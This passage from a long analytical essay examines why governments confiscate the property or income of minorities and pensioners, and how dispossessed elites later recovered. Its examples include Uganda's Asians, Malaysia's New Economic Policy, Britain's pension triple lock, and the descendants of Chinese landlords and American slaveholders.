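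Tanzania took property rather than trading licences. It nationalised banks and much of wholesale trade from 1967. In April 1971 it took over rented buildings worth more than 100,000 shillings (about £5,800), and paid nothing for those over ten years old. The law did not mention race, but most of the owners were Asian, and many families had put their savings into these buildings. President Julius Nyerere had opposed expelling Asians and had opened his party to them, and his government used Asian managers to start its nationalised companies. Even so, the Asian population fell from 88,700 in 1961 to about 52,000 in 1971.

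In 1973 Tandon predicted that Asians would be safer in Tanzania than in Kenya, where he expected an alliance between rich Asians and African politicians to provoke the poor. Crowds looted Asian shops and raped Asian women during a failed coup in Kenya in 1982, but otherwise his prediction has not come true. Kenya recognised its Asians as the country's 44th tribe in 2017, and its 2019 census counted about 90,000 citizens and foreigners of Asian origin. Tanzania's best-known billionaire, Mohammed Dewji, is of Indian descent.

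### Malaysia's thirty per cent

Malaysia's Chinese were too numerous to expel. Around independence in 1957, their leaders had accepted a special position for the Malays in return for easier citizenship, and most Chinese became citizens as a result. Malays dominated politics and the army, while Chinese families owned most of the businesses not owned by foreigners.

The bargain broke down in May 1969, when opposition parties with many Chinese supporters did well in an election. Rioting in Kuala Lumpur killed 196 people by the official count, most of them Chinese, and other estimates are several times higher. The government suspended parliament for almost two years. In 1971 it introduced the New Economic Policy, which aimed to reduce poverty among all groups and raise the share of company equity owned by Malays and other indigenous people (*Bumiputera*) to 30 per cent by 1990. Malays also received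 preference in university places, government jobs and contracts. From 1975, larger manufacturers needed a licence, which could require them to sell shares to Malays.

| Share of company equity | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Malays and other Bumiputera | 2.4% | 19.3% |
| Chinese Malaysians | 27.2% | 45.5% |
| Foreigners | 63.4% | 25.4% |
| Others and unidentified owners | 7.0% | 9.8% |

According to these official figures, the Malay share came from foreigners, and the Chinese share rose by even more. The change was easier because the economy grew by about 6.7 per cent a year. If company wealth grew at the same rate, it was about 3.7 times as large by 1990. Chinese holdings would then have become about six times as large, and even foreign holdings would have grown by almost half, despite their smaller share.

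The policy also helped poor Malays. Official poverty in Peninsular Malaysia fell from about 49 per cent of households in 1970 to about 15 per cent in 1990, although rapid growth would have reduced it anyway.

Critics have good reason to complain. State funds held many of the Malay shares, and well-connected politicians and businessmen gained far more than farmers did. In what Malaysians call "Ali Baba" deals, a Malay obtained a licence or contract and a Chinese partner did the work, which added costs without creating new Malay businesses. Many Chinese families sent their children abroad to study because of the university quotas, and some of the children never returned. The Chinese share of the population fell from about a third in 1970 to 23 per cent in 2020, though lower birth rates also contributed.

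Malaysia has no agreed point at which the Chinese will have given enough. The government kept preferences for Malays after 1990 because Malay ownership had not reached the target, and it still has not by the official measure, which uses the face value of shares. In 2006 researchers at a Malaysian think tank used market values, counted state-controlled companies as Malay, and estimated the Malay share at about 45 per cent. The think tank withdrew the study after the government objected, and the lead researcher resigned.

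### Indonesia's protected tycoons

In 1959 Indonesia banned foreigners from retail trade in rural areas. Most of the traders affected were Chinese, who also bought farmers' crops and lent them money. Some army commanders forced the traders out of the villages, and more than 100,000 people left for China. Beijing protested and sent ships to collect them, but soon dropped the dispute because it wanted to keep President Sukarno as an ally.

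General Suharto, who replaced Sukarno in the mid-1960s, closed Chinese schools, banned Chinese writing in public and pressed Chinese Indonesians to take Indonesian names. He also made a few Chinese businessmen enormously rich. Liem Sioe Liong received valuable privileges to import cloves and mill flour, and two of Suharto's children owned shares in his bank.

Ordinary Chinese shopkeepers faced the same resentment without having the same privileges. In May 1998, a week before Suharto resigned, rioters burned Chinese shops and homes in Jakarta and other cities, including Liem's house. Many of the dead were poor Indonesians trapped in burning shopping centres. An official inquiry verified dozens of rapes, mainly of Chinese women, and found signs that organised groups, some with links to the security forces, had provoked part of the violence. Most Chinese Indonesians were citizens by then, but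 few policemen or soldiers tried to protect them.

Suharto's successors improved the legal position of Chinese Indonesians by lifting the restrictions on Chinese culture and passing a more equal citizenship law in 2006. Families of Chinese descent still own many of the largest companies, but politics is riskier. Basuki Tjahaja Purnama, the governor of Jakarta and a Christian of Chinese descent, lost an election in 2017 after huge protests by Islamist groups. A court then jailed him for blasphemy.

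### Thailand and Vietnam

Chinese immigrants could assimilate more easily in Thailand than in Indonesia. Chinese and Thai religious traditions were compatible, many Chinese men married Thai women, and from 1913 the law gave citizenship to children born in Thailand. Thai kings had long appointed Chinese merchants to collect taxes and sometimes made them nobles.

Assimilation also involved coercion. From the late 1930s, nationalist governments reserved some jobs for Thais and closed most Chinese schools. In the 1950s Chinese businessmen protected themselves by giving generals and police chiefs seats on their boards, much as Kenya's Asians later did with politicians. China's 1949 revolution cut off most of the immigration that had helped keep the community separate. Many leading Thai business families and politicians, including the former prime minister Thaksin Shinawatra, have Chinese ancestors.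 Their families kept their property but gave up their Chinese surnames and much of their language.

South Vietnam tried something similar in 1956, when it made Chinese people born there citizens and barred foreigners from many trades. Citizenship gave them little protection after the Communists won the war in 1975. In March 1978 the government closed about 30,000 private businesses in Ho Chi Minh City, many of them Chinese-owned, and tried to send traders to farm in the countryside. Over the next year, officials let many leave by boat if they paid in gold, and thousands drowned.

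Greed explains only part of the exodus, since most of the around 250,000 people who crossed from northern Vietnam into China were miners, fishermen, dockers or farmers with little to confiscate. Vietnam was quarrelling with China and feared that its Chinese minority would help an invader. China's support for the minority made them look more dangerous. China invaded in February 1979 but withdrew within weeks, leaving the remaining Chinese no safer. Vietnam's 2019 census counted about 750,000 ethnic Chinese, roughly half the number in the mid-1970s. Market reforms since 1986 have let them return to trade.

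### Whether economic damage deters expulsion

The expected damage seems to have slowed some governments but not stopped them from pushing minorities out. Tandon and Raphael write that Kenya and Tanzania held back because they had too few trained Africans to replace the Asians and because Britain offered aid. As the shortage eased, they had less reason to wait. Vietnam's rulers were harder to deter because they wanted to abolish private trade anyway.

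An example shows why Amin and Kenya's leaders could treat similar firms so differently. Suppose an Asian-owned firm earns 100 a year but would earn only 20 under an army officer with no experience of the business. Expelling the owner costs the country 80 a year, but the officer gains 20. A minister who already receives 25 a year as the firm's partner would lose 5 by taking it over. The country would lose the same amount in both cases, so the leaders' choice depends on whether they would share the loss.

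Garrity found 139 mass expulsions worldwide between 1900 and 2020, and democracies carried out 17 per cent of them. Her count cannot show how often governments decided against expulsion because of the damage it would probably do.

### Whether a share for the majority buys safety

Malaysia has had no Chinese-Malay violence on the scale of 1969 since it introduced the New Economic Policy, which is the best evidence that giving the majority a share makes a minority safer. But Malaysia's Chinese had other advantages, including millions of votes and parties inside the government. Foreigners also gave up most of the ownership share that Malays gained. If the Chinese share had fallen by 17 percentage points instead, far more Chinese might have resisted or left. A strong police force and strict limits on speech about race probably also helped keep the peace.

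The policy was only partly a negotiated settlement, since Malay leaders designed it while parliament was suspended. The more freely negotiated bargain of 1957 had failed to prevent the riots, perhaps because it did little to make Malays richer. If so, a minority has to share wealth widely enough for ordinary people to notice. Indonesia's tycoons shared theirs mainly with Suharto's circle, and the protection failed when he lost power. Kenya doesn't fit this explanation, because its Asians have shared profits mostly with the elite and have still kept their businesses through several changes of president.

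Sharing ownership did not protect Uganda's Asians either. In May 1970 Obote announced that the state would take 60 per cent of the largest companies, but Amin overthrew him eight months later and did not feel bound to leave the owners the other 40 per cent. In December 1971 Amin called Asian leaders to a conference, accused them of cheating and refusing to mix, and asked them to suggest a way forward. They answered that a small community lacked the authority to make such large changes, and left these to the government. Mamdani calls this an astonishing failure of imagination. A better answer might have made no difference, since Tandon and Raphael suspect that Amin had already decided to expel the Asians.

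## Pensioners and others living on state promises

Uganda's Asians lost their property although the country needed their work. State pensioners do no current work for their income, which is why Robin Hanson used retirees as his comparison. Yet rich democracies have mostly kept paying them as their numbers grew. According to *Family Matters* (Grant, Green and Evans, 2023), Britain had 9 million people aged 65 or over in 1990 and 13 million in 2020. It will probably have 18 million by 2050, a quarter of the population. Pensioners are still a minority, so their pensions depend on younger people at least tolerating the cost.

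A pensioner usually has a promise of future payments rather than an asset. In a pay-as-you-go system, taxes on today's workers pay for today's pensions, with little or no money set aside. A government can therefore break the promise by paying less the next month, without evicting anyone.

### Why younger people keep paying

One explanation is that not working makes retired people unusually effective in politics. In *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003) describe workers who divide their political effort between the interests of their age group and those of their occupation. A teacher may care about both school budgets and pensions, but after retiring can concentrate on pensions. In *Gerontocracy, Retirement, and Social Security*, the same economists add that an hour of lobbying costs a retired person less in lost earnings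 than it costs a worker. Unemployed people also have time to lobby, but they rarely do as well. Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin point to another difference between the two groups: nearly everyone expects to grow old.

Suppose each worker pays £3,000 a year towards pensions until 67, then receives £12,000 a year for twenty years. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a 25-year-old would be better off if the system closed tomorrow, because the future pension is worth less today than 42 more years of payments. A 50-year-old would be worse off, because he can't recover his past payments and has only 17 more years to pay before he receives the full pension. The break-even age is about 32. Everyone older has a selfish reason to keep the system, and they easily outnumber younger adults.

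This works only if workers believe that the next generation will pay in turn. If they think the pension has an even chance of surviving until they retire, the break-even age rises to about 45.

Younger people have another reason to pay for pensions, since many would otherwise have to support their own parents. Past contributions also make a pension feel like property. The American Conservative's *Burnham Takes Risky Gamble on Pension Reform* explains that British pensioners regard theirs as a right because they paid into a National Insurance scheme, although no fund holds their money. The law may not treat a pension as property. In 1960 the US Supreme Court let the government stop the Social Security payments of Ephram Nestor, a deported former communist who had paid in for 19 years, because his contributions had not given him a property right.

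### Attempts to separate the causes

If old people's votes were the main cause, democracies should spend more on pensions than dictatorships do. In *Do Democracies Have Different Public Policies than Nondemocracies?*, Mulligan, Gil and Sala-i-Martin compared countries with similar economies and populations and found little difference, with democracies spending slightly less, if anything. The paper also found no clear difference in other redistributive policies across 142 countries between 1960 and 1990. These results are hard to reconcile with votes being the main cause. But pension spending is an imperfect measure of pensioners' safety, because a dictator can spend heavily on retired soldiers and officials and still cut everyone else's pension whenever he likes.

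Working-age benefit claimants in Britain can vote, as pensioners can, but benefit changes between 2010 and 2022–23 favoured older people. Grant and colleagues report that the changes left adults under 40 an average of £669 a year worse off and people over 60 £429 better off. The reason may be that most workers expect to draw a pension one day, but few expect to spend years on unemployment or disability benefits. Older people also vote more often, and the Conservatives relied on them heavily, so voting power could also explain the difference.

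People may protect pensioners without any self-interest. A New Statesman article from David Cameron's time as prime minister describes focus groups whose members defended pensioners as vulnerable and deserving, rather than because they or their own parents might benefit. *Deservingness Heuristics and Policy Attitudes toward the Elderly in an Aging Society* (2022), a Japanese survey experiment, found, however, that working-age people were more opposed to state support for the elderly than older people were, though the economically insecure supported it without reservation. Japan has one of the oldest populations in the world, so other countries may be heading the same way.

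Concern for family also makes old people less selfish as voters. Grant and colleagues surveyed 6,021 British adults in 2022 and found that 65 per cent of those over 60 wanted more spending on free vocational education, even if it meant higher taxes. Support was 9 percentage points higher among those with struggling younger relatives. In surveys reported by East Asia Forum (2023), 31 per cent of Japanese people over 60 said policy should put the young first, compared with 14 per cent in the United States. This generosity may depend on old people feeling that their pensions are safe. *Between solidarity and self-interest*, an experiment in eight European countries, found that older people were much less willing to support education spending if pension cuts would pay for it.

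### Britain's triple lock

Since 2011 British governments have promised to raise the state pension every April by the highest of inflation, average earnings growth and 2.5 per cent. They have suspended this "triple lock" only once, in 2022. Over time, the lock raises the pension by more than any one of the three measures would. If prices rise by 5 per cent in one year while wages stand still, and wages catch up the next year while prices stand still, prices and wages both end up 5 per cent higher, but the pension ends up 10.25 per cent higher.

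*Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?* (Rickman, 2026) reports that the state pension rose by 89 per cent between 2011 and 2026. It would have risen by 66 per cent if it had followed earnings and 60 per cent if it had followed prices. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (2026) puts the pension's cost at £154 billion a year. LBC's *Pension triple lock to be key driver of public spending pressure* reports an official forecast that this cost will grow from 5 per cent of national income to about 9 per cent by 2075–76, and that the triple lock will account for about a third of the increase.

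The rule also did what its designers wanted. The Week's *Unpicking the triple lock* notes that the share of pensioners in poverty after housing costs has fallen from 40 per cent in 1990 to about 15 per cent now, below the rate for working-age adults. The full pension, at around £12,500 a year, is still the lowest in the G7. Resolution Foundation's *What a ratchet* (2026) argues that the pension has reached the right level and should now follow earnings, with temporary protection when prices jump.

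A small cut to another benefit showed how dangerous this subject is for politicians. In July 2024 the new Labour government limited a winter fuel payment to the poorest pensioners. More than nine million people lost the payment, and the change was supposed to save £1.5 billion a year. In *Reeves insists she understands voters' concerns after Labour election setbacks*, Hughes (2025) reports that many people blamed the cut for Labour's heavy losses in the local elections of May 2025. The next month the government restored the payment to about three quarters of pensioners.

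Prime Minister Andy Burnham therefore took a risk when he announced on 29 September 2026 that the government would "adjust" the triple lock from April 2030. Under the new rule, the pension would still rise every year by at least inflation or 2.5 per cent, and by more if it would otherwise fall below its 2029–30 level relative to earnings. Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?* notes that the government has not yet introduced a bill and that the change would come after the next election. It also reports that the Institute for Fiscal Studies called the promised saving of £15 billion a year by 2039–40 "very uncertain".

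This cut is far milder than earlier confiscations. Pensions would stop gaining permanently on wages, but they would not fall, either in absolute terms or relative to wages. Opponents still accused Burnham of "picking on pensioners", and the Reform UK leader Nigel Farage promised to keep the triple lock (Clarke (2026), *Burnham vows to end triple lock to fund free social care*). ConservativeHome cites a YouGov poll from May in which 66 per cent of the public supported the triple lock and 14 per cent opposed it, though opinion split more evenly when the pollsters offered specific alternatives. In its autumn Budget, the government also raised poorer pensioners' tax allowance so that those living on no more than the full state pension would not start paying income tax in 2027 (Hargreaves Lansdown (2026), *Autumn Budget 2026 explained*).

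### France, Germany and the United States

French politicians retreated from raising the retirement age under pressure from people who had not yet retired. In 2023 President Emmanuel Macron's government had forced through a gradual rise in the minimum age from 62 to 64, despite huge protests. Under that change, someone who would have drawn a pension for 24 years from the age of 62 loses two years of payments, or about 8 per cent of the lifetime total, although each year's pension stays the same.

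In October 2025 Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu, who had no majority, offered to suspend the pension reform so that the Socialists would not bring him down. In December the National Assembly voted 247 to 234 for the budget bill containing the suspension, according to Senior Actu's *Retraite* (2025). It freezes the reform until January 2028. Gazette Info's *Suspension de la réforme des retraites* (2026) estimates that this affects 2.2 million people, and reports that those born in 1964 can retire at 62 years and nine months instead of 63. RTL's *70.000 néo-retraités supplémentaires* (2026) reports that the head of the national pension fund expected the suspension to add almost 70,000 retirements in 2026.

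Current pensioners gained nothing from this concession and may help pay for it. In July 2026 the official pension monitoring committee recommended not increasing pensions until 2030 (RTL's *Les pensions de retraite gelées jusqu'à 2030* (2026)). If prices rose by 2 per cent a year, missing four annual increases would cut a pension's real value by about 7.6 per cent, although the nominal amount would not fall.

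Germany also protected pensions. In December 2025 parliament voted to keep the standard pension at 48 per cent of the average wage until 2031. The standard pension is what someone receives after earning the average wage for 45 years. A group of young members of Chancellor Friedrich Merz's party had threatened to vote against the law, which they expected to cost about €120 billion in the following decade, but most of them gave way.

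In the United States, Social Security benefits would be cut if Congress did nothing. The program can pay only what its trust funds and current taxes allow, and officials forecast that the retirement fund will run out in the early 2030s. It could then pay about 78 per cent of scheduled retirement benefits, according to the National Institute on Retirement Security (2026), so a retiree due $2,000 a month would get $1,560. Congress faced a similar shortfall in 1983. It taxed the benefits of better-off retirees and delayed one inflation increase by six months. But it phased in the largest change, a higher retirement age, so slowly that people over about 45 kept a retirement age of 65, and only those aged about 23 or younger faced the full rise to 67.

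### What people lost when governments cut

Governments have sometimes made much deeper cuts when they ran out of money. The percentages in the table are approximate, and several depend on the worked examples below.

| Case | Method | Real loss |
|---|---|---|
| Latvia, 2009 | Open cut | 10% for seven months, later repaid |
| Detroit, 2014 (general city retirees) | Open cut and no more yearly increases | 4.5% at once, a third of the promised sum after 20 years |
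| Greece, 2010–13 (pension of €2,000 a month) | Repeated open cuts | Nearly a third |
| Argentina, 2008, and Hungary, 2010–11 | Seizure of private pension funds | Depends on what the state pays later |
| France, 1797 | Annuities cut to a third, the rest repaid in bad bonds | About two thirds |
| Germany, 1923 | Hyperinflation | Almost all, with a small part restored in 1925 |

From 2010, Greece's lenders demanded savings in return for rescue loans. A Greek pensioner on €2,000 a month had received 14 payments a year, counting holiday bonuses. By 2013 the bonuses had gone, and two cuts in 2012 had lowered the monthly payment to about €1,724. Her yearly income fell from €28,000 to about €20,700, a loss of 26 per cent before new levies, or nearly a third after inflation. People with small pensions lost less. Greece's highest administrative court ruled in 2015 that the 2012 cuts were unconstitutional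 but did not order the state to repay past losses. The government then replaced the pension rules with a new law, and in 2020 the court awarded back payments covering only eleven months.

Latvian pensioners did far better in court. Latvia's economy shrank by about 14 per cent in 2009, and the government, which also depended on foreign lenders, cut pensions from July by 10 per cent, or by 70 per cent for pensioners who still worked. In December the Constitutional Court struck down the cuts. The judges reasoned that the lenders' conditions could not override constitutional rights, and that parliament had not properly considered gentler alternatives. The state resumed full payments in February 2010 and repaid what it had withheld that year.

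Michigan's constitution guaranteed the pensions of Detroit's retirees, but after the city went bankrupt in 2013 a federal judge ruled that bankruptcy law overrode the guarantee. General city workers lost 4.5 per cent of their pensions and all future yearly increases. A pension of $100 that should have grown to $145 after 20 years will instead be $95.50, about 34 per cent less. Retired police and firefighters kept their full basic pensions and part of their increases. Charitable foundations and the state of Michigan reduced the losses by contributing hundreds of millions of dollars, partly to save the city's art museum from having to sell its collection. Most retirees also lost their city health cover. By comparison, some of Detroit's lenders recovered less than half of what they were owed.

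Argentina and Hungary took savings from workers' individual pension accounts. Argentina's congress moved about $25 billion or more from private funds into the state system in 2008. In 2010 Hungary formally let about three million members of private funds choose whether to stay, but threatened those who stayed with the loss of future state pension rights, and about 97 per cent left. Both states promised pensions in return, so nobody can calculate the loss yet. A Hungarian who was 30 at the time will find out in the 2040s. Argentines had reason to be suspicious, because after the 2002 devaluation their government had kept all but the lowest pensions frozen for years while wages rose. The Supreme Court ordered an increase of 88.6 per cent for one pensioner who sued, but the government didn't extend it to others.

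French annuitants in 1797 had lent money to the state in return for a yearly income, often for life. The revolutionary government had already been paying them in paper money that was losing its value. On 30 September, less than four weeks after a coup had purged the legislature, it decided to honour only a third of its debt, so an annuitant who had been due 900 livres a year was now due 300. It repaid the rest in bonds that holders could use to buy confiscated land, but these soon traded for a few per cent of their face value.

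German savers lost even more, though no law ordered it. When the government replaced its currency in November 1923, a trillion old marks equalled one new mark, so savings of 10,000 marks were worth a hundred-millionth of a new mark. A court ruled that month that a lender need not accept worthless paper as full repayment of a mortgage. Under pressure from that decision, parliament passed a law in 1925 that restored at least 12.5 per cent of the old value of savings bank deposits, but a smaller share for most government bonds. The savers could vote, but so could the farmers and businessmen whose debts had disappeared, and the state was the biggest debtor.

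The workers' pension system also lost its reserves, but it was still collecting contributions from current wages. Once the currency was stable, it could pay usable pensions again from those contributions, so workers' pension claims survived the crisis better than lifetime savings did.

### The samurai and the Indian princes

Samurai families made up about 6 per cent of Japan's population and lived on hereditary stipends, originally paid for military service, which few other Japanese could expect to receive. After the central government took over the lords' domains in 1871, the stipends it owed equalled about a third of its spending. It introduced conscription in 1873, which made the samurai unnecessary as soldiers, and at the end of that year it began taxing stipends and offering to exchange small ones for cash and bonds.

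In 1876 the government forced the roughly 313,000 remaining recipients to accept bonds instead of stipends. The largest stipends became bonds worth five years' income, paying 5 per cent interest, and the smallest became bonds worth fourteen years' income, paying 7 per cent. Interest replaced 25 per cent of the largest incomes and 98 per cent of the smallest. But most samurai had small stipends to start with, and a typical bond of about 415 yen paid 29 yen a year, much less than a labourer earned. Rice prices roughly doubled by 1880, which roughly halved the amount of rice the interest could buy.

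Samurai rebelled in several places. The largest revolt, in Satsuma in 1877, involved about 30,000 men, and the new conscript army crushed it. The men who abolished the stipends had mostly been samurai, but they now had government salaries and an army that did not depend on their old class.

The Indian princes had better legal protection. They had given up their states after independence in return for yearly tax-free payments, called privy purses, which the 1950 constitution guaranteed. By 1970 the purses cost about 48 million rupees a year, a tiny part of the budget, and inflation had roughly halved their value. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi wanted to abolish them to show she was serious about equality.

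The amendment to abolish the princes' privy purses needed two thirds of the votes in each house of parliament. In September 1970 it won 149 votes to 75 in the upper house, a fraction of a vote too few. Within days the president withdrew recognition from every prince, which would have stopped the payments anyway, but the Supreme Court ruled this illegal in December. Indira Gandhi called an early election, won a huge majority, and passed a new amendment that ended the purses in December 1971 without compensation. Some princes were popular enough to win seats in parliament, but there were fewer than 300 purses, and other Indians had no hope of inheriting one.

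### Votes, expectations and courts

Courts worked best for people who also had political support. Latvia's pensioners got their money back, while the Indian princes won their case but lost their privy purses a year later. Judges enforced the constitution in both countries, but a majority for abolishing the pensions of everyone's parents would have been much harder to assemble than one against a few hundred former rulers. Courts can still protect people by delaying the government, as they delayed Gandhi's. A delay helps a 75-year-old pensioner more than a dynasty, because the pensioner needs the payments for fewer years.

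Votes affect how governments make cuts. Politicians postpone changes until after elections, prefer inflation to open cuts, and put the largest losses on people who are years from retirement. But voting could not protect Greek pensioners when the state needed foreign loans to pay them, and debtors outnumbered or outmanoeuvred German savers. Dictatorships also spend about as much on pensions as democracies, which suggests that pension spending does not depend only on votes.

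People's expectation of growing old themselves, together with family ties, probably did most to protect pensioners in ordinary times, and votes turned it into policy. This expectation is consistent with the French concession to people still at work, and it helps explain why nobody outside the samurai's own ranks fought for them. The evidence cannot cleanly separate its effect from that of the belief that old people deserve support. The expectation is also the least secure protection in an ageing country, because workers who stop expecting a pension lose their selfish reason to fund one. In the earlier example, falling confidence would turn everyone between about 32 and 45 against the system.

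## Whether elite families recovered after confiscation

Many samurai who lost their stipends in 1876 found work as officials, policemen or teachers, because they had more schooling than most Japanese. A government can take away a family's income more easily than its education and connections. Economists and political scientists have followed several dispossessed elites for two generations or more, and mostly find that the descendants regained some advantage, though the original owners were not necessarily safe. These studies help show which losses were permanent and what families could rebuild.

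### How long advantages last without a revolution

Family advantages fade even without confiscation, so a recovery has to be compared with the normal rate of decline. Barone and Mocetti (2021), in *Intergenerational Mobility in the Very Long Run*, linked Florence's tax census of 1427 to tax returns from 2011 by surname. People whose surname ranked at the 90th percentile in 1427 earned about 5 per cent more in 2011 than people whose surname ranked at the 10th. A similar comparison for wealth gave a gap of about 12 per cent. Any gap after almost six centuries is remarkable, but a 5 per cent difference in earnings is small.

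Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility in England, 1858–2012*, found much slower decline. They used probate records for 18,869 people with rare surnames, whose bearers are probably related, and compared the average wealth of each surname group across five generations. About 70 to 75 per cent of a group's advantage, measured in logarithms, passed to the next generation. If a group starts out *R* times as rich as the average and passes on a fraction *b* of this advantage each generation, it will be *R* to the power *b*<sup>*n*</sup> times as rich as the average after *n* generations. The table shows the results for a group that starts out 100 times as rich.

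| Generations later | Times the average wealth if *b* = 0.45 | Times the average wealth if *b* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 31.6 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

Studies that compare individual parents and children usually find lower figures, closer to the middle column. Clark and Cummins think those studies understate persistence, because one person's wealth at death depends partly on luck, and averaging across people with the same surname removes that luck.

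But averaging can also overstate persistence. Suppose a tenth of the variation in wealth comes from things that people with the same surname tend to share, such as religion or region, and 90 per cent of this part passes to the next generation. The rest is particular to each person, and only 30 per cent of it passes on. The correlation between parents and children is then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.36. In a large surname group, the personal differences cancel out and only the shared part remains, so persistence estimated from the averages is 0.9. That figure is correct for the group but far too high for predicting how a rich man's son will do.

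Families can also keep their relative position in this way while becoming poorer. English death duties could halve every large fortune and still leave the same families at the top. The surname studies therefore provide a rough baseline, but neither tests what happens when a government singles out an elite and takes everything.

### What China and Russia took

Between the late 1940s and 1953, the Chinese Communists singled out landlords, confiscated their land, animals, tools and houses, and gave some 300 million peasants more than 40 per cent of the country's farmland. According to official figures, landlords had made up just under 5 per cent of the rural population and owned 38 per cent of the land, or about eight times the average per person. Villagers denounced landlords at public meetings and killed many of them. Estimates of the death toll vary widely, but many are between one and two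 million.

Private industry in China lasted until 1956, when the state took control of it and paid the former owners 5 per cent a year on an official valuation. The payments stopped in 1966 at the start of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's ten-year campaign against supposed enemies of communism. Red Guards ransacked the homes of former landlords and capitalists, and schools and employers discriminated against their children. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about two million, and many of the victims had never owned much.

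In Russia, the Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land in 1917 without compensation. In 1918 they nationalised industry, took over large houses in the cities and repudiated the old government's debts, which made its bonds worthless. Estimates of executions during the civil war range from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand. One or two million people emigrated. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin's police shot about 680,000 people, including many survivors of the old elite but also workers, peasants and communists.

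### How far the descendants recovered

Alesina, Seror, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Persistence Despite Revolutions*, used Chinese archives and modern census and survey data to compare the grandchildren of the old rural elite with those of other families. The revolutions largely removed the differences between elite and other families in the short run, but the elite's grandchildren earned 16 per cent more than other families' grandchildren and had about 11 per cent more years of schooling.

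The grandchildren's 16 per cent earnings advantage is a real recovery from a period when having a landlord grandfather was a serious handicap, but it is small compared with what their families had lost. Land and earnings are not directly comparable, but a landlord with eight times the average holding surely had an advantage of far more than 16 per cent. The grandchildren had become somewhat better-paid employees and businesspeople, but had not regained their grandparents' position as landowners.

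The Russian evidence is less direct because few records connect families before and after 1917. *The Two-Pronged Middle Class* (Lankina and Libman, 2021) compares places rather than families. The empire divided its subjects into legal estates: nobles, clergy, merchants, peasants and the *meshchane*, townspeople who included shopkeepers, craftsmen, small landlords and a growing number of professionals. Stanford REAP's *The Surprising Persistence of Pre-Communist Social Structures in Russia* puts the meshchane at about 10 per cent of the population. Lankina and Libman matched 423 districts in the 1897 census to about 2,000 modern ones, leaving out Moscow and St Petersburg.

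Districts that had a larger share of meshchane in 1897 have a larger share of university graduates today. Each extra percentage point of meshchane is associated with about 0.3 points more graduates, compared with an average of 13 per cent. The pattern was already visible under communism. A region with 10 points more meshchane in 1897 had about 1 point more of its population in graduate jobs in 1980, compared with an average of 4.2 per cent. When Mikhail Gorbachev allowed private cooperatives in the late 1980s, a region had about 138 more of them for each extra point of meshchane, compared with an average of 1,840.

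These figures might reflect towns rather than families. A town with a tsarist university or a good hospital could keep attracting educated people even if every old family had left. Places and families can fare differently after an upheaval. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) found that elite families adapted after China's Ming dynasty fell in the seventeenth century, while the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time.

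To check whether families mattered, Lankina and Libman had a polling agency ask Russians which estate their grandparents or great-grandparents had belonged to. People who reported meshchane ancestors were more likely to have had parents who were Soviet civil servants, teachers, doctors or engineers, but no more likely to have had parents in the highest state positions. The survey depends on what people know or choose to believe about their ancestors, but its results are consistent with the regional data.

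American slaveholders' descendants seem to have recovered most completely. *The Intergenerational Effects of a Large Wealth Shock* (Ager, Boustan and Eriksson, 2021) compared white southern households that were equally rich in 1860 but had different shares of their wealth in enslaved people. Suppose two planters each had $50,000, including $30,000 in enslaved people for one and $10,000 for the other. Emancipation alone would leave them with $20,000 and $40,000. If their grandsons did equally well, the first family had made up the difference.

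Households with more slaves had lost substantially more by 1870. Bunk's *White Americans' Hold on Wealth Is Old, Deep, and Nearly Unshakeable* reports losses of 38 per cent at the median and 75 per cent at the top. But the slaveholders' sons had almost caught up by 1900, and the grandsons had fully caught up by 1940. Ager and colleagues wrote in their working paper that the grandsons had surpassed their counterparts in education and occupation, but in the published article they claim only that the grandsons caught up.

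This recovery is relative to other rich white southerners, who had also suffered from the war, so it doesn't show that any family regained its 1860 wealth. Former slaveholders also lost much less than Chinese landlords or Russian nobles. Most kept their land, and many freed people had to farm it as sharecroppers because they had none of their own. White southerners who opposed Reconstruction had regained control of every southern state government by 1877. The South is therefore a case of an elite that lost one kind of property but kept most of its local power.

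### Skills the new rulers wanted

Education was the main way elite families recovered in China and Russia. Lenin had wanted officials and managers to earn no more than workmen, but he changed course when it became clear that peasants and workers alone could not provide the staff for rapid modernisation. The state kept the empire's schools, hospitals and universities running and needed people who could work in them. Lankina and Libman find that prison camps tended to be in places where the educated estates had once been numerous, and note that the camps used skilled prisoners in sensitive industries.

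Old families often chose careers in medicine, science or the arts, where party membership mattered less. They also passed on habits that are not recorded in official statistics. In *Response to Comments on Estate Origins of Democracy in Russia*, Lankina describes educated people sharing a communal flat with someone of peasant background. They all had the same few square metres but differed greatly in their manners, reading and ambitions for their children.

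The timing in China also suggests that recovery depended on what the state would reward. From 1966 to 1977 there was no normal university entrance exam, and political background counted heavily when universities began admitting students again. Landlords' children who reached adulthood in those years could make little use of their parents' learning. The exam returned in 1977, the government began removing the old class labels in 1979, and private business gradually became legal, so the landlords' grandchildren could compete. Similarly, Shiue and Keller found that after the Ming collapse, families exposed to more destruction turned towards careers in the imperial civil service, which recruited by examination.

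Attitudes may have mattered as well as knowledge. Alesina and colleagues report that the elite's grandchildren were more likely to consider hard work critical to success and were more favourable to markets and education. It's hard to tell how much these attitudes caused their success, since people who have done well often credit hard work. A better clue comes from Russia, where a region's pre-war meshchane share predicts how many people say they would like to start a business, but its literacy in 1897 does not. Lankina and Libman therefore argue that families passed on a taste for enterprise separately from schooling. Private trade had mostly been illegal for sixty years, though many families must have kept some experience of it through the black market.

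### Marriage, hidden wealth and restitution

In the American South, connections seem to have mattered more than skills and enterprise. Ager and colleagues found that slaveholders' sons tended to marry into other former slaveholding families. A son whose father had lost most of his wealth could marry the daughter of a man who still had land, a bank or a friend in the state government. In the published article, Ager and colleagues conclude only that such networks "may have aided in recovery". According to Alesina and colleagues, kinship networks also survived the Chinese revolutions. But relatives who had all lost their land could more easily offer one another advice and introductions than capital.

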